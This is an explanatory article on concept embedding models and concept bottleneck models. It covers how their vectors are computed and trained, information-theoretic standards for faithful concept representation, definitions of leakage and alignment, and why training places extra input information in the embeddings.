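# Do Concept Embeddings Faithfully Represent Their Annotated Concepts?

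## What is a concept embedding model?

A concept embedding model (CEM) is a neural network that classifies an input using properties that people can name. Given a photograph of a bird, it estimates whether the bird has each property on a fixed list, such as white wings or brown upperparts. It then predicts the species from the vectors (short rows of numbers) it has computed, one for each property, whereas older models of the same family used a single number per property. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) introduced the design and claimed that its vectors are interpretable as well as good for accuracy. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) notes that many researchers regard CEMs as the state of the art among models with vector concepts, but argues that the design favours accuracy over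 interpretability.

### Concept bottleneck models

Concept embedding models belong to a wider family called concept bottleneck models (CBMs). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) gave this family its present form. CBMs need annotated concepts, which are human-named properties with a ground-truth value for every training example, written c_i for the i-th concept. A concept may be binary (white wings or not), categorical (wing colour) or continuous (wing length).

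A CBM has two parts. The concept encoder predicts each concept from the input. For a binary concept, it outputs a concept score, which is the predicted probability that the concept is present. The label predictor then predicts the label using only these concept predictions, so the layer between the two parts is a bottleneck.

The standard test bed is Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Koh and colleagues used 112 binary attributes as concepts. Because the original annotations were noisy, they took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same values. For example, if most crows in the data are annotated as having black wings, every crow gets that label. These concept labels therefore describe the species, and only indirectly the bird in the picture.

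There are three ways to train the two parts:

- In independent training, the encoder learns to predict concepts from inputs, while the label predictor learns from the true concept values. The two parts meet only at test time.
- In sequential training, the encoder comes first, and the label predictor then learns from the encoder's outputs, errors included.
- In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising the label loss plus λ times the concept loss. (A loss is a number that grows with the model's errors.) A large λ makes concept errors expensive; at λ = 0 only an ordinary classifier remains.

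On CUB, Koh and colleagues found that the jointly trained CBM came closest to the accuracy of an ordinary classifier. It misidentified the species in 19.9% of images, compared with 17.5% for a network with no concept training, 24.0% for the independent CBM and 24.3% for the sequential one. All three CBMs mispredicted individual concepts about 3% of the time, so they hardly differed in concept accuracy.

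CBMs also differ in the input they give the label predictor. A hard CBM rounds each score to 0 or 1, usually at a threshold of 0.5. A soft CBM passes on the score unchanged. A logit CBM passes on the logit z, which can be any real number and which the sigmoid function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts into a score between 0 and 1. Rounding discards the difference between a score of 0.6 and one of 0.9, and *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) describes the resulting loss of accuracy as a trade-off for preventing information leakage, in which concept predictions carry unintended information. In the CUB experiments of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who call the hard version "Boolean" and the soft version "Fuzzy", the hard model identified 67.1% of birds correctly and the soft one 73.0%. Parisini and colleagues use the terms more narrowly, with hard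 CBMs always trained independently and soft and logit CBMs always trained jointly.

A hybrid CBM adds units without concept annotations to the bottleneck. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) examined using such units to capture information that the annotated concepts leave out. The label predictor uses both the annotated and unannotated units.

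### Interventions

The bottleneck lets a person correct the model. In an intervention, the person replaces a predicted concept value with their own, and the label predictor recomputes the label. For example, a radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an X-ray artefact can set "bone spur" to absent and see the new diagnosis. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on knee X-rays, using the true concept values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error in the arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

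The replacement value depends on the type of CBM. In a hard or soft CBM, it is 0 or 1. A logit has no natural value for "certainly present", so Koh and colleagues set it to the 95th percentile of that logit over the training data when the concept is present and to the 5th when it is absent. On CUB they also corrected related concepts together, since someone who can see the wing colour can answer "red wings", "black wings" and "white wings" at once. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues did the same, with 28 groups covering the 112 concepts. These models usually represent a categorical concept as such a group, a set of yes/no concepts of which one is true.

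Interventions change only the model's computation. A successful correction shows how the predicted label depends on the predicted concept, but it does not show whether bone spurs cause arthritis.

### Entropy and mutual information

Much of the later argument depends on how much one quantity reveals about another, which information theory measures in bits. The entropy H of a variable is the uncertainty about its value: H = −Σ p·log₂ p, summed over the possible values and their probabilities. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits because its outcome is easier to guess. Mutual information is how much knowing one variable lowers the entropy of another: I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B), where H(A | B) is the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known. Suppose a witness reports the result of a hidden fair coin toss and is correct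 nine times in ten. The report lowers the uncertainty about the coin from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits, so it carries about 0.53 bits of information about the coin. A report made at random carries none. Software often uses natural logarithms and gives the result in nats, which can be converted to bits by dividing by ln 2, about 0.69.

A binary concept can carry at most 1 bit of information, and identifying a bird among 200 equally common species takes about 7.6 bits. A hard CBM therefore needs many concepts that together distinguish the species.

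### Why vectors replaced single numbers

A concept set is complete when the input provides no further information about the label once the concepts are known. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) writes this condition as I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0, where Y is the label, X the input and C the concepts. The paper argues that real datasets rarely meet this condition, because annotation is expensive and nobody can list in advance every property that a future task will need. When Espinosa Zarlenga trained soft CBMs on CUB with fewer concepts, their accuracy fell, and it fell more for independently trained models than for models that allow leakage.

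Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed CEMs to remedy this loss of accuracy. Hybrid CBMs had already recovered it, but their predictions hardly improved when the team corrected their concepts, presumably because the label predictor could still rely on the extra units. CEMs were designed to give each concept several units of its own, so that correcting the concept would switch all of them.

### From input to label in a CEM

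The computation runs as follows, for k concepts and vectors of m numbers each.

1. A network, for photographs a pretrained image model, turns the input into a latent code h, a list of numbers that all concepts share.
2. For each concept, two small layers turn h into two vectors. The "active" vector c⁺ is meant to represent the concept as present and the "inactive" vector c⁻ to represent it as absent. Each layer multiplies h by a learned matrix, adds a learned constant vector and applies a simple non-linear function.
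3. A scoring function reads c⁺ and c⁻ side by side and outputs the concept score p. It is a weighted sum followed by the sigmoid, and all concepts share the same weights.
4. The model mixes the two vectors in proportion to the score: ĉ = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻. This mixed vector is the concept embedding.
5. The model joins the k embeddings end to end into one list of k × m numbers, and the label predictor, a single linear layer, computes the label from it.

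Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used m = 16 for photographs, which gives a bottleneck of 1,792 numbers on CUB, compared with 112 for a soft CBM.

For example, let m = 2 and let the concept be "has white wings". For one photograph, the model computes c⁺ = (2, 0), c⁻ = (0, 1) and a score of 0.1, so it predicts that white wings are unlikely. The embedding is 0.1 × (2, 0) + 0.9 × (0, 1) = (0.2, 0.9). A birdwatcher sees that the wings are white and corrects the score to 1. The embedding becomes 1 × (2, 0) + 0 × (0, 1) = (2, 0), so the inactive vector no longer contributes. If the label predictor weights the two numbers by 1 and −1 for some species, the concept's contribution to that species rises from −0.7 to 2.

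The model computes both vectors from each photograph, whereas a word embedding lookup table stores one fixed vector per word. For a second bird, the same model might compute c⁺ = (1.5, 0.5) and c⁻ = (−0.5, 1), again with a score of 0.1. The embedding is then (−0.3, 0.95) before the correction and (1.5, 0.5) after it. After the correction, its contribution to the same species is 1, compared with 2 for the first bird. In a soft CBM, the same correction would send the label predictor the number 1 for both birds. Two birds with the same concept value and the same score can therefore have different embeddings in a concept embedding model, which would be impossible if c⁺ and c⁻ were fixed.

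The active and inactive pair also presupposes that a concept has two states. Wing colour is represented by several such pairs, and the original design has no obvious way to handle a continuous concept such as wing length unless it is first converted into yes/no questions.

### Training and RandInt

The model is trained jointly on labels and concepts. Its loss is the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, which compares the score p with the annotation. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, who write α for λ, set this weight to 5 on CUB and to 1 on their other datasets.

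To prepare the model for corrections, training also uses RandInt (short for random interventions), which replaces each concept score with its true value with probability p_int, independently for each concept. At the team's usual setting of p_int = 0.25, an average of 28 of the 112 scores for each training bird are replaced. When a score is replaced, the embedding equals c⁺ or c⁻ alone, so the label loss adjusts only the vector that matches the true value, which affects what the vectors come to store. At test time, the model uses its own predicted scores unless a person intervenes.

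The accuracy results supported the motivation, most clearly on an artificial dataset named Dot, which is built on two random arrows in the plane. The two concepts indicate whether each arrow points broadly along a fixed reference direction. The label indicates whether the arrows point broadly the same way as each other, which the concepts alone don't determine. The soft CBM scored 48%, no better than guessing, while the CEM scored 97%, matching a network trained without concepts.

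For a more realistic test, the team used CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs labelled with 40 yes/no attributes. They made each combination of the eight most evenly split attributes a separate label (256 in all) and supplied only six of the eight as concepts. Knowing all six still leaves four possible labels. The soft CBM reached 25.1% accuracy, the network without concepts 26.8% and the CEM 30.6%. On the full CUB concept set, the CEM reached 77.1%, about four points above the soft CBM.

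Vectors can improve accuracy even when no concepts are missing, by making up for a label predictor that is too simple. In the team's XOR data, the label is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present, so the two concepts determine it completely. The soft CBM still scored only 51%, against 99% for the CEM, because a linear label predictor cannot compute "exactly one of the two" from two single numbers.

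### Other datasets

Three artificial datasets let researchers control how strongly the concepts depend on one another.

- TabularToy extends the toy data of Mahinpei and colleagues. Each example has seven numbers computed from three hidden variables; the three concepts are the signs of those variables, and the label is whether at least two are positive. A parameter δ sets the correlation between the hidden variables, so TabularToy(0.25) has mildly related concepts.
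- dSprites consists of small black-and-white images of a square, an ellipse or a heart. Five binary concepts describe shape, size, rotation and position, and there are eight labels.
- 3dshapes consists of colour images of a solid object in a room, with six binary concepts for colours, size, shape and viewing angle, and twelve labels. In both image sets a parameter γ of 0 means unrelated concepts, and higher values add correlation.

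Parisini and colleagues used a version of HAM10K with 6,498 magnified images of skin lesions, each labelled benign or malignant, and 18 annotated visual features as concepts. To measure how complete each dataset's concepts are, they trained a label predictor on the true concept values alone. It was at least 99.9% accurate on CUB, HAM10K and the three artificial datasets. Its accuracy was 83.6% with only 22 of the 112 CUB concepts, and 84.0% with 10 of the 18 HAM10K concepts.

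## What would it mean for a vector to represent a concept faithfully?

In the strictest sense, a concept embedding ĉ is faithful when it carries all the information about its annotated concept c and no other information about the input x. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) wrote this standard as two conditions in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*.

- Sufficiency: I(ĉ; c) = H(c). Anyone who knows the embedding can recover the concept's value with certainty.
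- Minimality: I(ĉ; x | c) = 0. Someone who already knows the concept's value learns nothing more about the input from the embedding.

Sufficiency alone is a weak requirement, because an embedding that contained a complete copy of a photograph would be sufficient for every concept visible in the photograph.

Minimality is equivalent to requiring that the distribution of ĉ given the input be the same as the distribution of ĉ given the concept value. Two photographs of white-winged birds must therefore produce the same embedding or, if the model adds random noise, embeddings drawn from the same distribution. The embeddings of the two birds in the earlier example fail this test because they still differed after the birdwatcher's correction.

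### A two-bit example

A small example shows how an embedding can satisfy one condition and violate the other. Suppose each input is a picture of two lamps, each on half the time, independently of the other. The concept c₁ is "the left lamp is on" and c₂ is "the right lamp is on". The label is c₁ XOR c₂, which is 1 when exactly one lamp is on. A model then embeds c₁ as (c₁, c₂) and c₂ as just c₂.

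| c₁ | c₂ | Label | Embedding of c₁ | Embedding of c₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | 1 |

The first number of each embedding gives the concept's value, so concept accuracy is perfect and both embeddings are sufficient. The embedding of c₂ is also minimal, but the embedding of c₁ is not, because someone who knows that the left lamp is on can still learn from this embedding whether the right lamp is on. The embedding of c₁ therefore holds 1 excess bit, which is as much information as the concept itself contains.

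This excess bit is enough to determine the label, so a label predictor could ignore the embedding of c₂. A linear predictor could not compute XOR from (c₁, c₂), but the model could instead store (c₁, label), which carries the same information because c₁ and the label together determine c₂. The excess bit is therefore information about both the other concept and the label, and it is present even though the concept set is complete.

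### How far real models can meet the standard

Neither condition is likely to hold exactly outside such toy cases. An embedding cannot contain more information about a concept than the input does, so the upper limit for any encoder is I(x; c), which may be lower than H(c). In CUB, for example, every bird of a species has the same annotations, so a photograph in which a branch hides the wings still has a value for "white wings". Almudévar and colleagues therefore train their models to maximize I(ĉ; c).

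Mistakes also break minimality. Suppose a hard CBM gets a concept wrong in 3% of images, equally often for both values. Its one-bit output then varies between images that share the same true value. The excess information is the entropy of an event with 3% probability, about 0.19 bits. Measuring how many bits are missing and how many are in excess is therefore more useful than asking whether the representation is faithful or not.

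### Binary concepts

A binary concept has two values, so it carries at most 1 bit. A strictly faithful embedding with no random noise takes exactly two positions, one for "present" and one for "absent".

A vector's number of dimensions does not determine how much information it carries. A sixteen-dimensional vector that takes only two values carries at most 1 bit, while a single real number can identify a photograph if it is different for every photograph.

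For a CEM to meet the standard, the vectors c⁺ and c⁻ would have to be the same for every input, and the concept score would have to be 0 or 1. The design of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues imposes neither restriction. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) shows the dependence on the input by writing the distribution of CEM embeddings as P(U | V, X), where U is the embeddings, V the concepts and X the input. Under minimality, this would reduce to P(U | V). *Towards Robust and Reliable Concept Representations* (2025) also criticizes CEM embeddings of the same concept for varying between inputs and including features unrelated to the concept.

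Two later designs come closer to the two-position ideal. In *V-CEM* (2025), the embeddings cluster around one average vector for "active" and another for "inactive". Almudévar and colleagues set a target of +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, and add random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The noise does not depend on the input, so it does not violate minimality. It reduces sufficiency only slightly, since the sign of the number still correctly indicates whether the concept is present about 99.9% of the time.

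### Categorical concepts

A concept with K values carries at most log₂ K bits, and its strictly faithful embedding takes K positions, one for each value. For example, a wing colour with four equally common values carries 2 bits. For a concept with K values, Almudévar and colleagues use a target of K numbers, with 3 for the true value and 0 for the others. The K positions are equally far apart, so every other colour is equally distant from red.

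One-vs-rest, the usual practice, splits a categorical concept into yes/no concepts, as in CUB. If wings come in four equally common colours, the colour carries 2 bits, but the four yes/no concepts carry 0.81 bits each, or about 3.25 bits in total. The total is higher because the answers overlap. A bird with red wings does not have blue ones, so knowing whether the wings are red gives 0.12 bits about whether they are blue.

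A faithful embedding of "red wings" must also contain those 0.12 bits, because the concept itself contains them. Finding information about one concept in the embedding of another is therefore not enough to show that the embedding is unfaithful. We also need to know how much information the two concepts' annotations share.

Splitting a multi-valued concept into binary ones can also harm predictions. Almudévar and colleagues trained a one-vs-rest CBM on toy data with four spiral-shaped classes of unequal size. It predicted the most common class too often and frequently gave several classes a probability near one, although only one class could be correct. A model that treated the concept as a single four-valued variable gave high probabilities to a second class only where the classes overlapped.

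Few designs treat a categorical concept as one unit. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025), which adds a concept bottleneck to an existing image generator, represents a concept with N values by N logits, not by a separate vector for each value. The closest design to a many-valued CEM appears to be in *Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (2026), where the active vector of a parent concept is a sum of vectors for its sub-concepts, such as "contains apples" and "contains pears", weighted by their predicted probabilities. But unlike the values of a categorical concept, these sub-concepts are not mutually exclusive, because a picture can contain both apples and pears. The model also computes the sub-concept vectors from each input, so they can vary as c⁺ and c⁻ do.

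### Continuous concepts

A continuous concept such as wing length has no finite list of values, so its faithful embedding should trace a curve, with one point for each length. Two birds with equally long wings share a point, and the curve must not cross itself, since the crossing point would stand for two different lengths. The simplest such curve is a straight line, which Almudévar and colleagues use by setting the target to 3 times the concept's value.

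Counting bits is harder for a continuous quantity such as length. An exact length takes infinitely many digits to write down, so the mutual information between a length and a perfect copy of it is infinite. To get a finite number, we have to fix a resolution or a noise level. For example, wing lengths spread evenly over a range of 32 cm carry 5 bits when measured in steps of 1 cm, and each halving of the step adds one bit.

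Noise limits the information in a similar way. Suppose wing length follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the embedding is three times its value plus noise of variance 1. The embedding then carries ½ log₂(1 + 9), or about 1.66 bits, about wing length. An observer could use it to estimate wing length to within about a third of a standard deviation. The same noise hardly affects a binary concept embedded as ±3.

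A claim that an embedding is sufficient for a continuous concept therefore needs a stated precision. A claim that it is minimal also needs one, because tiny deviations from the curve could in principle encode the whole photograph.

CEMs need some adjustment to handle continuous concepts. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) adapts them by multiplying each embedding by the predicted concept value. If the embedding before multiplication were the same for every input, the resulting vectors would all lie on one straight line through the origin and would meet the strict standard. If the model computes the embedding from the input, as the original CEM does, each input has its own line, whose direction can carry other information. De Santis and colleagues count CEMs among the models that leak extra input information to gain accuracy.

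*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) trained CEMs on concept labels between 0 and 1. These labels are probabilities, so they do not make the concepts themselves continuous. A label of 0.7 for "white wings" means that the wings are probably white, and does not measure how white they are.

### Why an ordinary probability fails the strict standard

Even the single number in a soft CBM fails the strict standard. Suppose a model gives half of the white-winged birds a score of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, and gives half of the remaining birds 0.1 and the other half 0.4. A threshold of 0.5 recovers the concept perfectly. But the score takes four values while the concept takes only two, so the score holds 1 excess bit.

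That bit may be harmless. Perhaps the less certain scores belong to blurred photographs, in which case the score reveals something about the camera. It may also reveal something about the label. Parisini and colleagues illustrated this with two binary concepts and the label c₁ OR c₂, which is 1 when at least one concept is present. They compared the scores for the first concept in three models:

- In a hard CBM, the scores before rounding lay close to 0 and 1, apart from a group of uncertain cases near 0.5.
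- In a soft CBM with a concept-loss weight of 1, the scores also differed according to the second concept and the label.
- In a soft CBM with a weight of 0.01, the scores followed the label more closely than they followed the concept.

The hard CBM and the soft CBM with a weight of 1 had practically the same concept accuracy, because thresholding keeps only whether a score is above or below 0.5. Minimality would rule out both the harmless blur and the information about the label. Some researchers therefore use weaker standards that target particular kinds of excess information.

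### No more information than the annotation carries

Parisini and colleagues use the annotations as the baseline. Concepts usually carry some information about the label, because otherwise they would be useless for predicting it. In the OR example, if each concept is present half the time independently of the other, knowing c₁ gives 0.31 bits about the label. A representation of c₁ that carries the same 0.31 bits has gained nothing improper.

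A learned concept has concepts-task leakage when it carries more information about the label than its annotation does (I(ĉᵢ; y) > I(cᵢ; y)). It has interconcept leakage when it carries more information about other concepts than its annotation does. Both definitions apply to binary, categorical and continuous concepts, although the continuous case again requires a finite precision.

To illustrate the concern about the label, Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of those concepts describes. If the model stores evidence of spread in its representation of tumour grade, a clinician who corrects the grade may also change the stored evidence of spread.

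Espinosa Zarlenga restates both definitions but incorrectly writes the interconcept condition as I(Ĉᵢ; Cᵢ) > I(Cᵢ; Cᵢ), where Ĉᵢ is the learned representation of concept i and Cᵢ is its true value. No representation can satisfy this, because the right-hand side equals H(Cᵢ), the total uncertainty about the concept, which is the most information any variable can provide about it. The accompanying diagram refers to another concept, Cⱼ, so the intended condition must be I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).

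Both conditions detect the problem in the lamp example. The annotation c₁ gives 0 bits about the label and 0 bits about c₂, while its embedding gives 1 bit about each. The embedding of c₂ passes both. For the interconcept comparison, Parisini and colleagues instead compare the mutual information between two learned representations, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ), with that between their annotations. For the lamps, this also gives 1 bit against 0, but mutual information is symmetric, so the comparison cannot show which embedding contains the excess information.

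Any embedding that meets the minimality condition also meets these weaker ones. If ĉ contains no information about the input once the concept is known, it cannot contain further information about the label or other concepts through the input. For a sufficient embedding, the excess I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) equals I(ĉ; y | c), the information the embedding adds about the label once the concept is known. This can never exceed I(ĉ; x | c).

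An embedding can pass both tests and still contain excess information. For example, it could store the colour of the sky, provided the sky is unrelated to the label and to every annotated concept. Comparing concepts in pairs can also miss information about combinations. Suppose there is a third lamp, c₃, and the embedding of c₁ also contains c₂ XOR c₃. This extra bit reveals nothing about c₂ or c₃ individually, so if the label depends only on c₁, the embedding passes every comparison while holding 1 excess bit.

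### Alignment

The definitions so far concern statistical patterns in a dataset. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) instead ask when a person can give one of the model's variables the name of a concept they already understand. They imagine someone with a display of the model's variables and a set of knobs that each control one property of a scene. If the colour knob moves a variable in a predictable way and no other knob moves it, the person can call that variable "colour".

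They call the properties that cause the input generative factors. A representation is aligned when each of its interpretable variables M can be written as M = μ(G, N), where G is a single factor that the person understands, N is independent random noise and μ is a function. There are two conditions:

- As long as G keeps its value, M does not change when someone forces the other factors to change, apart from noise.
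- Averaged over the noise, M always rises as G increases, or always falls.

The embedding of c₁ fails the first condition. If someone leaves the left lamp on and switches on the right one, the embedding changes from (1, 0) to (1, 1).

Because the definition of alignment involves forced changes, alignment can detect errors that are not visible in the dataset. Suppose the birds with black wings in a dataset are exactly the birds with black beaks. An encoder that uses only the beak could produce a two-position embedding of "black wings" that is sufficient and minimal on that dataset. But if someone edited a photograph to change only the beak colour, the embedding would change, which shows that it is aligned with beak colour rather than wing colour.

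The second condition adds a requirement that mutual information does not measure. A curve for wing length could place 12 cm next to 30 cm and 13 cm at the far end. The curve would still be sufficient if each length had its own point, but a person could not tell what a small movement along it meant.

Alignment is more lenient than minimality in one respect, because the noise N may come from the input, like the random grain in a photograph. A concept score that varies only with its concept and the grain can be aligned without being minimal. If the score also varied with lighting or background, it would not be aligned, because those are other generative factors.

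Marconato and colleagues extend the definition to blocks of variables, which suits embeddings. Each block may depend on only one block of factors, but the numbers inside it may mix those factors freely. This covers a categorical concept stored as K numbers, or a position stored as an angle and a distance. They replace the rising-or-falling condition with a requirement that the average relationship be reversible and simple enough for a person to anticipate. How simple it must be depends on the person, so the definition is less precise for vectors than for single numbers. They suggest user studies to determine how simple is simple enough.

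#### Why alignment rules out leakage

Marconato and colleagues also prove that an aligned representation cannot leak. They measure leakage as the improvement in predicting a label that the represented concepts should not help with. Their example uses dSprites. An encoder learns shape and size from full annotations, and the label then depends only on whether the object is nearer the top-right or the bottom-left corner. The argument has four steps:

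1. Someone sets the object's position independently of its shape and size, so the label is unrelated to shape and size.
2. In an aligned representation, each variable depends on shape or size, plus independent noise.
3. The variables are therefore statistically independent of the label.
4. Even the best possible predictor that reads them does no better than one that knows only how common each label is, so the leakage is zero.

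This argument is sound, but another claim in the paper seems to be mistaken. The paper states that leakage can be zero only if the representation contains no information about the excluded factors, G′. It bases this on the data-processing inequality, the rule that processing cannot create information, which it applies as I(M; y) ≥ I(M; G′). But the label depends on the representation's variables only through G′, so the rule gives the opposite, I(M; y) ≤ I(M; G′). For example, a representation of shape might also store the object's horizontal position. If the label depends only on an independent vertical position, the representation will not help to predict it, and the measured leakage will be zero. Zero leakage for one label therefore does not establish alignment. The proof that alignment prevents leakage does not use I(M; y) ≥ I(M; G′).

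The proof also bears on a disagreement about what causes leakage. Marconato and colleagues cite earlier researchers who blamed it on representing discrete concepts with continuous numbers. In one of those researchers' examples, a model must tell cats from dogs using only "has a tail" and "has fur", and succeeds because the continuous scores carry other clues. Marconato and colleagues instead attribute leakage to the scores' dependence on other properties of the animal. On their account, a continuous score for fur that depended only on fur would not leak. Both views seem compatible with the fact that continuous numbers can carry extra information, though they need not.

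Annotations do not guarantee alignment either. In the dSprites experiment, the training objects were all in the centre of the image. When test objects appeared near the edges, the variables for shape and size helped predict position, even though the encoder had learned from complete annotations of both concepts.

### Another use of the word "leakage"

Research on language and speech models sometimes uses "leakage" for almost the opposite problem. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) studies models that have no vector reserved for each concept, so researchers look for a subspace, a set of directions within the model's vectors, that represents the concept. In this paper, leakage is how accurately a classifier can still recover the concept from what remains outside that subspace.

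Two of their other measures are closer to the standards for concept embeddings. "Retention" is a classifier's accuracy in recovering the concept from the subspace, so it corresponds to sufficiency. "Purity" is a classifier's error rate in recovering a different concept from the same subspace. Low purity resembles interconcept leakage, although an error rate does not subtract the information the two concepts share.

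Naowarat and colleagues applied these measures to how the language model BERT represents gender in short biographies. Logistic regression (a standard linear classifier) and LEACE (a method designed to erase concepts) both found gender subspaces with the best possible retention. Removing the LEACE subspace left almost no recoverable information about gender, while removing the logistic regression subspace left a substantial amount. A subspace can therefore contain everything the model represents about a concept even when some of that information is also present outside it.

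In the lamp example, the value of c₂ is in both its own embedding and the embedding of c₁. Both meanings of "leakage" apply here. Naowarat and colleagues would say that c₂ leaks, because a classifier can find it outside its own embedding. In the terms used for concept bottleneck models, the leakage is in the embedding of c₁, which also contains c₂.

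## Why does training put extra information into the embeddings?

A concept embedding model (CEM) is trained with a concept loss and a label loss, and only the concept loss uses the concept annotations. That loss is computed from the concept score, which is a single number, but the label predictor receives a whole vector. Under the strict standard, the vector for a binary concept may take only two values, yet neither loss penalises it for taking more. The label loss also falls whenever the vector contains information that helps predict the label.

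### What the concept loss leaves free

Joining a concept's active vector c⁺ and inactive vector c⁻ end to end gives a vector u of 2m numbers. The concept score is p = σ(w·u + b), where w is a vector of 2m learned weights. The gradient of the concept loss with respect to u is (p − c)·w, where c is the concept's true value, so this loss pushes u only along w. Moving u at right angles to w changes neither the score nor the concept loss. With m = 16, the setting that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues used on CUB, the concept loss acts on one of u's 32 directions, and only the label loss acts on the other 31.

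Suppose m = 2 and the score depends only on the first number of c⁺ minus the first number of c⁻. One bird has c⁺ = (3, 7) and c⁻ = (0, −2). The difference is 3, so the score is σ(3), or about 0.95. Another bird has c⁺ = (13, −40) and c⁻ = (10, 6). The difference is again 3, so the score and concept loss are the same. But the label predictor receives roughly (2.9, 6.6) for the first bird and (12.9, −37.8) for the second.

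The concept loss constrains the embedding even less than the count of 31 suggests. When the score is 1, the embedding equals c⁺. For any value of c⁺, some c⁻ gives the weighted sum its required total, so the concept loss alone doesn't rule out any value of the embedding. Parisini and colleagues also point out that this architecture lets any amount of information flow from the input through the vectors to the label, as long as c⁺ and c⁻ together still predict the concept.

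The CUB bottleneck uses 1,792 numbers to represent 112 yes/no facts. The CUB models of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compute all of them from a latent code h of only 16 numbers. The layer that turns h into an active vector is reversible unless its 16 × 16 matrix maps some direction to zero, because its non-linear function leaves positive numbers unchanged and only shrinks negative ones. In principle, the active vector for "white wings" therefore contains everything in h, including any information about the beak, the belly and the species.

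Much of the extra information is present from the start, when the weights are still random, and the loss has no term that would remove it. The closest thing is weight decay, which pulls all weights slightly towards zero. The label loss acts on all 16 numbers of each embedding and makes the useful part of this information easier for the label predictor to extract.

RandInt, the training step that replaces some scores with true values, also encourages the embeddings to hold extra information. If it replaced every score in a soft concept bottleneck model (CBM), the label predictor would receive only zeros and ones. In a CEM, the predictor would still receive vectors that vary from photograph to photograph, and the label loss would be lower if those vectors held label information that the concepts lack. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under standard assumptions, minimising the label loss with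 every concept set to its true value amounts to keeping all the label information that is in the input but not in the concepts. The paper treats RandInt as an approximate form of this objective.

### Accuracy above the ceiling

A model may not use the spare room in its embeddings, but its accuracy can prove that it does. If every embedding depended only on its own concept, the label predictor could not be more accurate than the best possible guess from the concept values.

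Dot is an artificial task with two random arrows. Each concept indicates which half of the plane an arrow points into, and the label is 1 when the arrows are less than 90° apart. If both arrows point into the same half, each arrow's angle from the middle of that half is equally likely to be anywhere from −90° to 90°. If we plot one angle against the other, the possible pairs fill a square with sides of 180°. The arrows are more than 90° apart only in two corner triangles, each with two sides of 90°, which together cover a quarter of the square. The best guess is therefore "less than 90° apart", and it is right 75% of the time. If the arrows point into opposite halves, the opposite guess is right 75% of the time, by the same argument with one arrow reversed.

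Accuracy from the concepts alone has the same 75% ceiling on the Trigonometric task in the same paper. Each example comes from three independent random numbers, a₁, a₂ and a₃, each as likely to be positive as negative. The three concepts are their signs, and the label is 1 when a₁ + a₂ is positive. Half the time a₁ and a₂ have the same sign, which determines the label. In the other half, the label depends on which of the two is further from zero. The signs don't show this, so a guess is right half the time, and the total accuracy is 50% + 25% = 75%.

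Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues reported these accuracies:

| Task | Ceiling from true concepts | Hard CBM | Soft CBM | CEM | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | 75% | 48.0% | 48.2% | 97.1% | 97.6% |
| Trigonometric | 75% | 77.8% | 98.4% | 98.4% | 98.5% |

The CEM is more than 20 points above the ceiling on both tasks, so its bottleneck must contain information that the concepts do not. The hard CBM's 77.8% on the Trigonometric task may be luck, because the standard error with only 600 test examples is about 1.8 points. On Dot, both scalar models fall well below 75%, because the best guess depends on whether the two concepts match, which is the XOR problem again.

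We can also put a lower limit on the excess in bits. The Dot label has 1 bit of entropy, and the true concepts provide 0.19 bits of it. A predictor that is right 97.1% of the time needs at least 0.81 bits of information about the label, so the CEM's bottleneck holds at least 0.62 bits beyond what the concepts provide. On the Trigonometric task, the concepts provide 0.5 bits and the excess is at least 0.38. These figures are for the whole bottleneck, so we can't tell from them which embedding holds the excess.

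*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) defines leakage about the label as the shortfall itself, I(Y; X | C) > 0, meaning that the input could explain more of the label than the concepts do. This quantity is a property of the dataset, so it is better understood as the size of the incentive to leak. Dot, for example, has a shortfall of 0.81 bits whatever model someone trains on it, even a hard CBM that leaks nothing.

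Real datasets seldom have such clear accuracy ceilings, but researchers can remove concepts and measure how accuracy changes. In experiments by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, CEMs trained on a random 28 of the 112 CUB concepts identified 76.8% of birds correctly, compared with 77.1% for CEMs trained on all 112. Parisini and colleagues cite the same series of experiments as evidence that accuracy stays essentially the same even without 90% of the concepts. Models with less opportunity to leak do much worse. In Espinosa Zarlenga's later experiments with 22 concepts, an independently trained soft CBM reached only 47.6%, while a hybrid CBM with 500 unannotated units reached 73.3%.

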